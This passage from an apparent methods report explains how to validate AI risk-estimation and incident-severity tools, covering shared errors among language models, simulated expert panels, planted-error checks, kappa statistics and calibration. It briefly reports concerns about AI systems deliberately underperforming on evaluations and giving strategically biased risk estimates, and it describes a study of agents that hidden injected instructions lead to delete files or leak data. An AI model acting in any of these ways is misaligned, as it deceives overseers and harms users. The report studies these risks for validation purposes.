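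A bad difficulty label has probably affected estimates in one case. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. In an earlier SaferAI study, the human experts noticed that this time overstated the technical difficulty of a task called "Unbreakable". In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave the same questions to panels of simulated experts, each played by a language model. For this task, the simulated experts put the chance of successfully developing malware at 51 to 61 per cent, while the human experts put it at 30 to 39 per cent. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the inflated time may explain the gap.

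One flawed benchmark can affect a whole risk model, because SaferAI uses the same sample of tasks for every factor it links to that benchmark. Murray and colleagues are most concerned about scores that understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers did too little to bring out its abilities or because the system deliberately underperformed. Such scores would make the estimates from all of their risk models too low at once. They expect this possibility would matter more than any other factor in a model that included it.

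Earlier figures can also influence people and language models that are supposed to make fresh estimates. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of SaferAI's ransomware study, the briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who pay lose 550,000 dollars. The question concerned only the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each of two language models multiplied the two figures and started from 165,000 dollars. Their estimates with AI assistance were below the baseline without it. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI capability, while the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's estimate rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level.

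The baseline in that case was correct and the panels misread it. But two models from different companies made the same mistake, so someone who saw only their answers could have taken the agreement for confirmation.

### A shared language model

Many AI risk tools now depend on a language model to read reports or supply estimates. Two tools that use the same model are likely to share its mistakes, and using different models only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. In one set of benchmark results, two closely related models from Meta's Llama family gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated relationship, the figure was more than 99.8 per cent. More accurate models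 also tended to share more errors, so the two best models available may be less independent than two mediocre ones.

Two models can give the same wrong answer because it is a common mistake among models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a way to distinguish this from a closer connection between the two models. It takes the cases where at least one of them is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. It then compares this with the share expected if the two models made errors independently, but gave each question's common wrong answers as often as other models do.

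The same method could test two severity tools. Suppose each gives the wrong level for 20 of 100 incidents with known answers, and they give the same wrong level for 12 incidents. If they never give two different wrong levels for the same incident, at least one tool is wrong on 28 incidents, and they make the same error on 12 of those 28, or 43 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 incidents and at least one on about 36. If other pairs of tools choose the same wrong level half the time when both are wrong, the expected share is about 2 of 36, or 6 per cent. The gap suggests that the two tools have something in common that the other tools lack.

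### When convergence should raise confidence

Jackson and colleagues argue that the field should build several risk models instead of looking for the best one. They write that confidence increases when models built on different assumptions reach similar estimates. When the estimates differ, modellers learn which assumptions matter most.

Agreement between tools is additional evidence only if the tools can go wrong separately. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that ransomware losses will exceed 4 million dollars, and a tool gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If the tool predicts that losses will exceed 4 million, the probability rises to 80 per cent. If a second tool with the same accuracy and independent errors predicts the same, the probability rises to 94 per cent. If the second tool always gives the same answer as the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent.

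Most pairs of tools fall somewhere in between. Let *n* tools have errors with the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two tools. Averaging the tools' estimates gives

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent tools, the variance would be σ² / *n*. The number of independent tools that would do as well as the *n* related ones is therefore

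effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 5 tools | Effective number of 20 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the errors of five tools have a correlation of 0.8, the five count as about 1.2 independent tools. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, or 1.25. If each tool's errors have a standard deviation of 4 million dollars, averaging the five tools reduces it to 3.7 million, compared with 1.8 million if their errors were independent.

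Even these figures measure only how much the errors vary around their mean. If every tool copied a cost per attack that makes its estimates 3 million dollars too low on average, the average of the tools' estimates will also be 3 million dollars too low, however many tools there are.

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between the tools' errors, which nobody can calculate without true values. The correlation between their estimates can't be used instead, because two good tools will both give low figures for small incidents and high figures for large ones, even if their errors are unrelated. Without true values, evaluators can try several plausible values of *r* and see whether the decision changes.

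A rough calculation from Spiro's forecasting data gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively, so averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of 11 points.

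The correlation between the models' errors is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it looks, although Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise". Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two people forecasting fair coin tosses might each give about 50 per cent, with small, unrelated variations. If those variations have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correlation between their errors is about 0.96, although neither person has any misconception about coins. Averaging forecasts removes neither shared misconceptions nor the error that comes from the shared outcome, so the effective number is still the right guide to what a third forecast adds.

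A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority answer was often wrong even then, because models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

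Simulated experts provide particularly little independence when they all run on one model. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same persona. The simulated experts then revised their estimates after another language model summarised the arguments.

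| Difference per task (percentage points) | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Between personas on one model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Between models with the same persona | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Mediation removed most of the disagreement between personas but hardly any of the disagreement between models. Someone who saw only one model's final answers could mistake five estimates within half a point of each other for near certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models. Neither measure gives a value for *r*, because the difference between two estimates does not show how far either is from the truth.

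SaferAI's own consistency test has a similar limit. Its simulated experts' estimates based on Cybench scores and those based on BountyBench scores differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This suggests the choice of benchmark had little effect, but the same language model interpreted both sets of scores, so it could have made the same error in both.

Jackson and colleagues argue for using multiple models by citing weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models with better predictive skill. Forecasters can measure that skill every day, but nobody has the outcomes needed to learn the weights for AI catastrophes. The same workshop discussed standard components that several groups could reuse, such as lists of attackers' steps. These would save work and make risk models easier to compare, but every reused component makes agreement between the models less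 informative.

### AI systems that estimate the risks of AI systems

Using a language model to estimate the dangers of language models may be circular because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the estimator has the same kind of architecture as the systems it assesses. For example, if the estimator does not identify a new way to exploit software, its estimates may also leave out the possibility that other models could find it. Training on similar text can give the estimator and the assessed system the same blind spots, even without any intent to mislead.

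Jackson and colleagues also worry that as AI systems become more capable and better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, their estimates could become strategically biased to serve other ends. For example, a model's estimate that its own developer's next system is safe would be weak evidence, whatever the reason for the estimate. They do not present a case in which this bias has occurred, and they don't think the concern justifies excluding estimates made by AI. Human experts are scarce and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Jackson and colleagues call for rigorous validation and for combining automated estimates with human oversight.

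Human oversight helps less if the humans consult the same models. Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear influence after accounting for the movement of both towards the truth. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so it can't rule out a modest influence. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters. A validator who wants an independent human check should ask the experts to record their first estimates without AI help.

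A simple test for circularity is to repeat the estimates with models from several developers and check whether each model gives more lenient estimates for its own developer's systems. This test can't detect a bias that all the models share. Detecting a shared bias requires evidence that no language model produced, such as results from trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI help.

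### Tracing each input to its origin

The most useful first step is a table that traces every input to its original evidence. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and the level of confidence. The table for an invented ransomware tool might begin like this.

| Input | Where the developers got it | Original evidence | Independent replacement |
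|---|---|---|---|
| 10 criminal groups | Police report | Police investigations | Security companies' counts |
| 300,000 dollars per attack | Earlier tool | Insurance claims from 2021 | Recent survey of victims |
| 0.5 chance of completing the last step with AI | Five personas on one language model | Training data and the briefing | Trial with human participants |
| Difficulty of benchmark tasks | Ranking by a language model | Task descriptions | Ranking by security experts |

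The third column often matters more than the second. If three reports all quote the same insurance claims, the table should count them as one source.

Even a correct citation may not support the number next to it. In one of SaferAI's models, the notes for a 50 per cent success rate cite a security company's finding that 6 per cent of its alerts concerned suspicious PowerShell scripts (a common way for attackers to run commands). To test its reviewer, SaferAI wrote a deliberately false version that used the same finding to justify a success rate of 85 per cent. The notes in both versions include a warning that the source material is weak. A reviewer therefore needs to check how the estimate was derived from the evidence, as well as where the evidence came from.

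Climate scientists trace which models borrow from one another by looking for shared code. They also group models by how similar their outputs are, which can reveal a relationship that the documentation leaves out. Evaluators could do the same with AI risk tools. If two supposedly unrelated tools make the same odd errors on the same incidents, evaluators should ask the developers whether the tools share data or a language model.

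### Removing or replacing inherited inputs

Once the table shows which inputs came from an earlier tool, evaluators can replace them one at a time and rerun the new tool after each change. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the copied cost of 300,000 dollars with a newly measured 450,000 raises the estimate from 9 million to 13.5 million. Correcting this error would change a decision that depends on whether losses exceed 10 million, but not one that depends on whether they exceed 4 million.

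The same figure can affect a tool in more than one way. Experts who saw the old cost figure in their briefing may have based other estimates on it, such as how much a criminal group would invest in an attack. Changing the figure in the formula would not change those estimates. Validators can measure this influence by giving the old figure to a random half of the experts and withholding it from the rest. With simulated experts, this test is easy to repeat many times.

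### Planting known errors

Another check is to insert an error on purpose and see whether anyone notices. SaferAI did this with one of the cybersecurity experts who review its baseline estimates. The expert had to assess 12 probabilities, three of which SaferAI had falsified along with the written reasons for them. SaferAI told him that the scenario might contain false values, but not how many or where.

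| Step of the attack | Original best guess | Falsified best guess | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining greater access privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

The expert questioned all three errors in the right direction. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and three errors. A reviewer who catches only 37 per cent of such errors would catch all three about one time in twenty.

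The warning probably made him more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be. SaferAI also reports his comments on only the three falsified estimates, so we cannot tell how often he objected to genuine ones. Someone who called every estimate wrong would also have caught all three. He suggested 60 per cent for the first step, which is closer to the original 50 than to the false 85, but we cannot tell whether this was his own view or whether seeing the false figure had raised his estimate.

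A stronger version would use several reviewers, give some of them no warning, vary the size of the errors and count false alarms. Large errors are the easiest to spot, and an inherited error that has gone unnoticed for years probably looks plausible.

Planted errors can also test the tool itself. If a severity tool receives an earlier tool's rating along with the incident reports, evaluators could raise the earlier rating by two levels on a random half of the incidents and leave the reports unchanged. If the new ratings on those incidents rise by one level on average, the tool passes on about half of the planted error. If the new ratings are based independently on the reports, they should hardly change.

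### Testing on data that no ancestor used

The remaining check is to test the tool on incidents that were not used to build it or any earlier tool it is based on. Developers need to check more than their own training data, because an earlier tool's designers may have tuned its weights on the test incidents, and the underlying language model may have been trained on accounts of them.

Spiro's data show how hard this problem is to repair afterwards. The three language models answered questions that had been resolved as early as 2019, so they may have already known some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were both correct and more than 95 per cent confident, which covered 27 per cent of the questions. When the flagged questions were removed, Claude's average squared error rose from 0.161 to 0.212. But the filter removes only correct answers, so it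 would make any forecaster look worse, including one with no leaked knowledge. It also misses any leaked question whose answer only one or two of the models knew.

Evaluators can choose test cases by date to avoid incidents that were used to build the earlier tool or train the language model. If the tool dates from 2024 and the model's training data end in January 2025, they can use incidents that happened after January 2025. But new incidents from the database behind the earlier tool will still leave out the kinds of harm that nobody reports to it. To find errors that came from the database, evaluators need test cases from another source, such as insurance claims or hospital records.

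## Checking severity ratings against human raters

Insurance claims and hospital records show what some incidents cost and how badly people were hurt, but no record measures how serious it is when a hiring tool ranks women below men or a chatbot humiliates a teenager. For harms like these, evaluators usually compare the tool's ratings with ratings from people who read the same reports.

CSET, the research centre behind the AI Incident Database's older severity scale, calls harm intangible if nobody can observe it directly or if it has no physical effect. It considers data on tangible harm more consistent and less noisy. The wording of severity scales reflects this difference between tangible and intangible harm. MIT's FutureTech research group gave experts a five-level scale for each of ten types of harm.

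| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under $10,000 | None to minor injuries | None to noticeable bias |
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
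| Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Systemic oppression at global scale |

Anyone with a reliable figure for the loss can look up its level, unless the loss is between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range the scale omits. Applying the last column takes judgement. For example, two careful readers could disagree about whether a bank's lending software shows "systemic" discrimination, which is Minor, or "widespread" discrimination, which is Substantial.

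Mylius noticed the same problem in spot checks of the MIT tracker in 2025. In perhaps 20 per cent of incidents, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points on the 0-to-10 scale then in use. These gaps were more common for qualitative types of harm than for quantitative ones.

### Exact match, kappa and weighted kappa

Exact match is the share of cases that two raters rate the same. Suppose a person and a tool each rate 20 incidents from 1 (negligible) to 3 (severe).

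| | Tool: 1 | Tool: 2 | Tool: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Person: 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Person: 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

They match on 12 + 1 + 1 = 14 incidents, so the exact match is 0.70. But both of them rate most incidents 1, so they would often match by luck. If each kept the same totals but assigned the ratings at random, both would choose 1 with probability 14/20 × 14/20 = 0.49. They would both choose 2 with probability 0.04 and 3 with probability 0.01, which makes 0.54 altogether. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

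kappa = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Ordinary kappa counts a 1 against a 2 the same as a 1 against a 3. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. In the table, six incidents are one level apart and none are two levels apart, so the total is 6 × 1 = 6. Random assignment would on average put 6.4 incidents one level apart and 2.8 two levels apart, for a total of 6.4 × 1 + 2.8 × 4 = 17.6.

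weighted kappa = 1 − (observed total / chance total) = 1 − 6/17.6 = 0.66

If two of the six disagreements were instead between a 1 and a 3, with the same row and column totals, exact match would still be 0.70 and kappa 0.35. But the observed total would double to 12, and weighted kappa would fall to 0.32.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all cases get the same rating. The MIT AI Risk Initiative once reported that only one incident in its tracker had a rating above negligible for direct environmental damage. A tool that rated everything negligible would match almost all of those ratings, but its kappa would be 0.

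*MHSafeEval* (2026) compares an AI model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues with the verdicts of two experts. The model matched the experts on 78 to 87 per cent of dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. This implies that chance alone would have produced a match on between 64 and 80 per cent. The experts judged only whether each dialogue was harmful, and any model score of 2 or more out of 5 counted as harmful, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5.

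Researchers often describe kappa in words, such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. These words are conventions, and a score described as "substantial" can still be too low. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses the agreement between two researchers as its standard for AI labels. The AI labels reached "substantial" agreement but did not meet that standard.

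### The MIT pilot

In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative published the most relevant test so far. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports of ten incidents and classified them under five taxonomies, following the same instructions as the AI models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for every rating.

The ten incidents included one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. The eight models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, and seven possible replacements: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic; Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google; and Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2.

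| Taxonomy | What the rater decides | Ratings | Models' agreement with the consensus, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How bad each of ten types of harm was | 100 | Several models reached the human baseline |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which of the law's risk tiers applies | 10 | Four of the eight models scored below zero |
| Causal | What caused the harm, when, and whether on purpose | 30 | Every model beat the human baseline |
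| Domain | Which of 7 broad kinds of risk | 10 | Most models were near the baseline |
| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower kinds | 10 | Models that fell short did so by about one incident |

The human baseline is how well the two reviewers agreed before their discussion. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level. The initiative suggests that they disagreed partly because the reports were incomplete, the reviewers differed in experience, and the taxonomies require judgement.

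The four models that scored below zero on the EU AI Act were Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2. To improve the prompt, the initiative had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications. It tested the clarifications separately and then together. With all five in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

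The initiative also ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94 per cent of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent. Haiku 4.5 was still one of the three models that beat the severity baseline most clearly, so a good score from a single run could be partly luck.

### What "meeting the human baseline" means

A weighted kappa of 0.31 means that the reviewers' squared disagreements added up to 69 per cent of what random assignment would have produced. Saying that a tool is "as good as the experts" at rating severity is therefore a weak claim, because the tool could match them and still get many ratings wrong. Kappa also tends to be low when most ratings are the same, and most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm, so the low figure does not prove that the reviewers were careless.

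Another difference is that the baseline compares the two reviewers with each other, while the models' scores compare each model with the reviewers' consensus. A consensus is normally closer to each reviewer than the reviewers are to each other. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and, after discussion, adopt each reviewer's rating for two of the other four. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches it on seven beats the baseline of six, even though it does worse than either reviewer.

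A fairer comparison uses the reviewers' original ratings and treats the model as one more rater. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a tool that searches a database for incidents relevant to a question, such as how often self-driving cars cause injury or damage. The raters judged whether incidents fitted the question, not how severe they were. Three people rated the incidents about self-driving cars, and four rated those about chatbots and self-harm.

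| Average kappa | Between two people | Between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: right kind of system | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cars: right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Cars: both | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right kind of system | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right kind of harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the combined judgement, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But it was much worse than people at recognising the relevant harm from self-driving cars, which the combined score doesn't show. Mengesha and colleagues call their test a sanity check, because it had too few raters to establish that the model is as good as a person. The researchers treat one rater's perfect agreement with the model on the chatbot incidents as a possible sign that the model's labels leaked to that rater. For a stronger test, they recommend at least five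 raters per topic, a second model, a second run, and a preregistered method of calculating uncertainty.

Another weakness of the MIT result is that the initiative revised the prompt and tested it on the same ten incidents. If six prompts were each right 60 per cent of the time, any one of them would have about a 17 per cent chance of getting eight or more of the ten incidents right. If their errors were independent, at least one of the six would do so about two times in three. Similar prompts make similar errors, which lowers that chance. But Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after seeing where models had gone wrong on those same incidents, so the new prompt may work better on them than on others.

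The initiative acknowledges that ten incidents are too few to interpret small differences, and one changed answer moves an exact-match score by 0.10 on three of the taxonomies. The 100 severity ratings are also less informative than 100 independent ratings would be, because they come from the same ten incidents. If both reviewers misread one report, up to ten ratings could be wrong.

A larger study is planned, with human-reviewed incidents set aside for later checks, but it does not appear to have been published yet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still states on its main tracker page that it has not completed a systematic validation study, but on its harm page it already describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts, and promises an article. The pilot covered only ten of the tracker's current types of harm, so it provides no evidence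 about the ratings for psychological harm, epistemic harm, or child sexual exploitation and abuse.

### AI judges that agree and experts who don't

High agreement can be as hard to interpret as low agreement. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades what AI agents do when an attacker hides instructions in the data they read, on a scale from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). Deleting a user's file is L3, and sending an attacker's message to an outsider is L4. A program with fixed rules set the reference level for each episode, and three AI judges rated 188 episodes from plain descriptions.

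The judges' agreement with each other was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two raters. But all three judges rated every L6 chain as L4. This shared mistake hardly affected the overall score because the sample contained only three L6 chains.

Most of the sample was much easier, with 94 episodes at L0 and 79 at L4. A judge that used only those two levels, rating every harmful episode L4, would match the reference 92 per cent of the time. Its weighted kappa would be 0.98, higher than the real judges' scores of 0.88 to 0.97. The study is therefore good evidence that AI judges can tell a successful attack from a harmless episode, but it provides very little evidence of how well they distinguish between levels at the top of the scale.

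The judges may have missed the chains partly because of the scale. In the L6 example, an agent sends data to an outsider and then deletes the sent email. In Owiredu-Ashley's own table, the first action is L4 and deleting an email is L3, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the harm had not got worse. When every judge departs from the reference in the same way, someone should check the reference as well as the judges. The previous section's warning about shared errors among language models still applies, because comparing the judges only with each other would not have revealed the missed chains or the possible flaw in the scale.

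Human experts can consistently disagree about severity. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They practised together for 90 minutes, then rated the responses separately. Their agreement on the severity of potential harm was about what chance would produce (alpha = −0.001). They disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide.

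One psychiatrist tended to score higher than another, giving the higher score in 52 per cent of comparisons and the lower one in only 15 per cent. For clarity about the AI's limits, the stricter psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of responses a 2 out of 5. In an interview, that psychiatrist said a high score required the AI to remind users that it was not a professional. The more lenient one accepted a response that did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeking help.

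Adding more raters would reduce random errors but wouldn't settle which of these standards is right. If one rater consistently gives a 2 where another gives a 4, their average of 3 depends on who was invited to take part. Jafari and colleagues argue that forcing a consensus would only hide such differences.

I think that argument is right about standards but too pessimistic about incident ratings in general. Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them missed a sentence in a report, and they can resolve that by talking.

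The near-zero alpha also overstates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. Across all the qualities they rated, their scores typically differed from their average by about half a point on a five-point scale. The strictest psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73, and when ratings cluster near one end of the scale, even small differences between raters can produce a very low alpha. Rating incidents is also a different task, because incident reports usually describe what happened to a real user, while the psychiatrists rated what a response might do to an imagined one.

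Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, got better agreement in a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people coded a random 150 of the incidents before discussing their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for whether to flag a plausible worst case, the judgement closest to severity. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about what went wrong as provisional because agreement was moderate. Developers of a severity tool could publish agreement separately for each type of harm and put less weight on ratings where agreement is low.

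### Running the check

The first step is to look for measured harm, because a court filing or an injury report is better evidence than raters' judgments, however many raters there are. For example, a tool and five reviewers might all rate a fraud's financial loss Minor after reading news stories that mention losses of $600,000. If a court judgment later puts the loss at $2.4 million, the correct rating is Substantial, even though the tool and the reviewers agreed on Minor.

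Official records also cover some physical harm. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 relevant reports for 2025. Incident databases also have gaps, which a later section covers. For types of harm with no measurements, the check has to rely on human raters.

The sample needs enough severe incidents. If a tool recognises all ten severe incidents in a sample, it could still miss up to 26 per cent of severe incidents in general, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With 30 out of 30, the limit falls to about 10 per cent. A random sample would contain few severe incidents, so evaluators have to seek them out. Selecting them by the tool's own ratings would leave out those it wrongly rated negligible, so it is better to look for reports that mention a death or a lawsuit. Adding severe incidents changes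 how much agreement is expected by chance, so evaluators shouldn't compare the resulting kappa directly with one from a random sample.

Before anyone adjusts the tool, evaluators should split the incidents into one set for improving the prompt and another that nobody uses until the final test. If the developers revise the prompt after seeing the errors in the final test, they need new incidents to test the revision.

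The reviewers should rate every incident independently, without seeing the tool's answers. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, two researchers instead marked whether they agreed with an AI model's labels. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but people may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. Once the independent ratings are recorded, the reviewers can discuss their differences and note why any rating changed. A reviewer who overlooked a fact should correct the rating. If reviewers apply different standards, evaluators can keep both ratings and report how the tool compares with each.

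The results should show whether the wrong ratings at each level of severity were too high or too low. In the MIT pilot, 43 per cent of the wrong ratings for the EU AI Act risk level were too high and 57 per cent were too low. But those figures combine all the models and prompts, so one model could have rated nearly everything too high while another rated nearly everything too low.

An average can also hide opposite errors by a single tool. Owiredu-Ashley's judges rated episodes slightly too high on average but rated the three worst too low. Suppose a tool rates 20 Minor incidents one level too high and 10 Severe incidents two levels too low. Its average error is zero, but a regulator who investigates only incidents rated Severe or above would miss all ten Severe incidents.

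## Comparing predictions with observed outcomes

Developers can test a tool that predicts how often something will go wrong by recording its prediction and later counting how often the problem occurs. OpenAI tested its Deployment Simulation this way in 2026, and the results show how much the assessment can depend on the choice of cases, scores and other predictions used for comparison.

### Setting up a fair test

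A registered prediction is fixed and recorded before anyone sees the outcome. The record should include a fully specified claim, the method of measuring the outcome, the scoring rule, and the simple predictions the tool has to beat. Without this record, a developer can find a good result in almost any data. For example, 20 kinds of misbehaviour, three ways of scoring and two possible time periods give a developer 120 results to choose from.

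A model of runway accidents is an example of a tool tested on cases that were not used to build it. The model estimates how often aircraft run off the end of a runway, land short of it or veer off its side. Its developers compared its estimates with the accidents since 1981 at eight US airports that had supplied none of the model's data on normal flights.

| Type of accident | Estimated rate per million | Actual rate per million | Accidents |
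|---|---|---|---|
| Landing overrun | 0.37 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Landing short | 0.06 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Veering off on landing | 0.18 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Take-off overrun | 0.09 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Veering off on take-off | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.40 | 15 |

The rates for each type are per million landings or per million take-offs. The bottom row counts both together, so the other rows do not add up to it.

The agreement was excellent for the total, as the developers said, but partly because two large errors largely cancelled out. The model's estimate was more than double the observed figure for landing overruns and about a third of it for take-off overruns. Some of this error could be due to chance. If the model was right to imply about 1.7 take-off overruns, five or more would occur about 3 per cent of the time, and one result that unusual is not very surprising when five types of accident are checked.

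The airports were new to the model, but the accidents had already happened, so the developers could have known the outcomes before they ran it. Registering predictions before the accidents happen rules this out. To keep the test data completely separate, the developers would also have had to exclude the eight airports' accidents from the records they used to fit the model.

Whoever measures the outcome should follow the recorded method and, if possible, not know the prediction. Someone who knows that a tool predicted 12 incidents may search harder for another after finding 11. The records also have to be complete enough for a reliable count, and many AI incidents never reach a database, as the next section explains.

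The simplest prediction to compare a tool against is that nothing will change. If a tool predicts 12 incidents and 11 happen, its prediction is close, but if 11 also happened last year, repeating last year's number would have been more accurate.

The developer should publish every registered prediction, with the size and direction of each error, because publishing only the best three of 20 predictions would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

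### Calibration when there are few events

Suppose a tool gives each of 20 AI products a 10 per cent chance of causing a reported incident this year, and five of them do. The tool implied about two. Even a calibrated tool can be unlucky, so a validator needs to know how often that much bad luck would occur. If the events are independent, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

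where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* products out of 20.

| Incidents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12.2% | 27.0% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 4.3% |

If the tool were calibrated, five or more incidents would occur about 4 per cent of the time, so such a result is fairly good evidence that the estimates were too low. But a regulator who tested 25 calibrated tools this way should expect about one to fail.

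The calculation assumes that incidents are independent. Suppose the 20 products run on four language models, with five products on each, and a fault in a model causes incidents in all five of its products. If each model has a 10 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance of five or more incidents is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. Five incidents would then be very weak evidence against the tool.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. If the true chance were 20 per cent, double the estimate, fewer than five incidents would still occur 63 per cent of the time. With 200 products and the same standard, a tool that far off would almost always fail.

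Most tools give different probabilities to different cases, so the usual check is to group similar predictions, for example those between 5 and 15 per cent, and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of its predicted events that happened. Each group needs enough events of its own.

### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score reflects both a tool's calibration and its ability to tell risky cases from safe ones. For each event, let *p* be the predicted probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

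Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. The tool in the first section that gave all 100 products a 10 per cent chance of causing an incident, when ten of them did, scores (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09. Suppose another tool gives 20 products a 40 per cent chance and the other 80 a 2.5 per cent chance, and eight of the 20 and two of the 80 cause incidents. The second tool is equally well calibrated but scores 0.0675, because it separates higher-risk products from lower-risk ones.

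The Brier score works badly for rare events. If a chatbot misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a tool that predicts one in 10,000 will on average score less than 0.1 per cent worse than a tool that gets the rate exactly right. For rates like these, the multiplicative error is easier to interpret:

multiplicative error = larger rate / smaller rate

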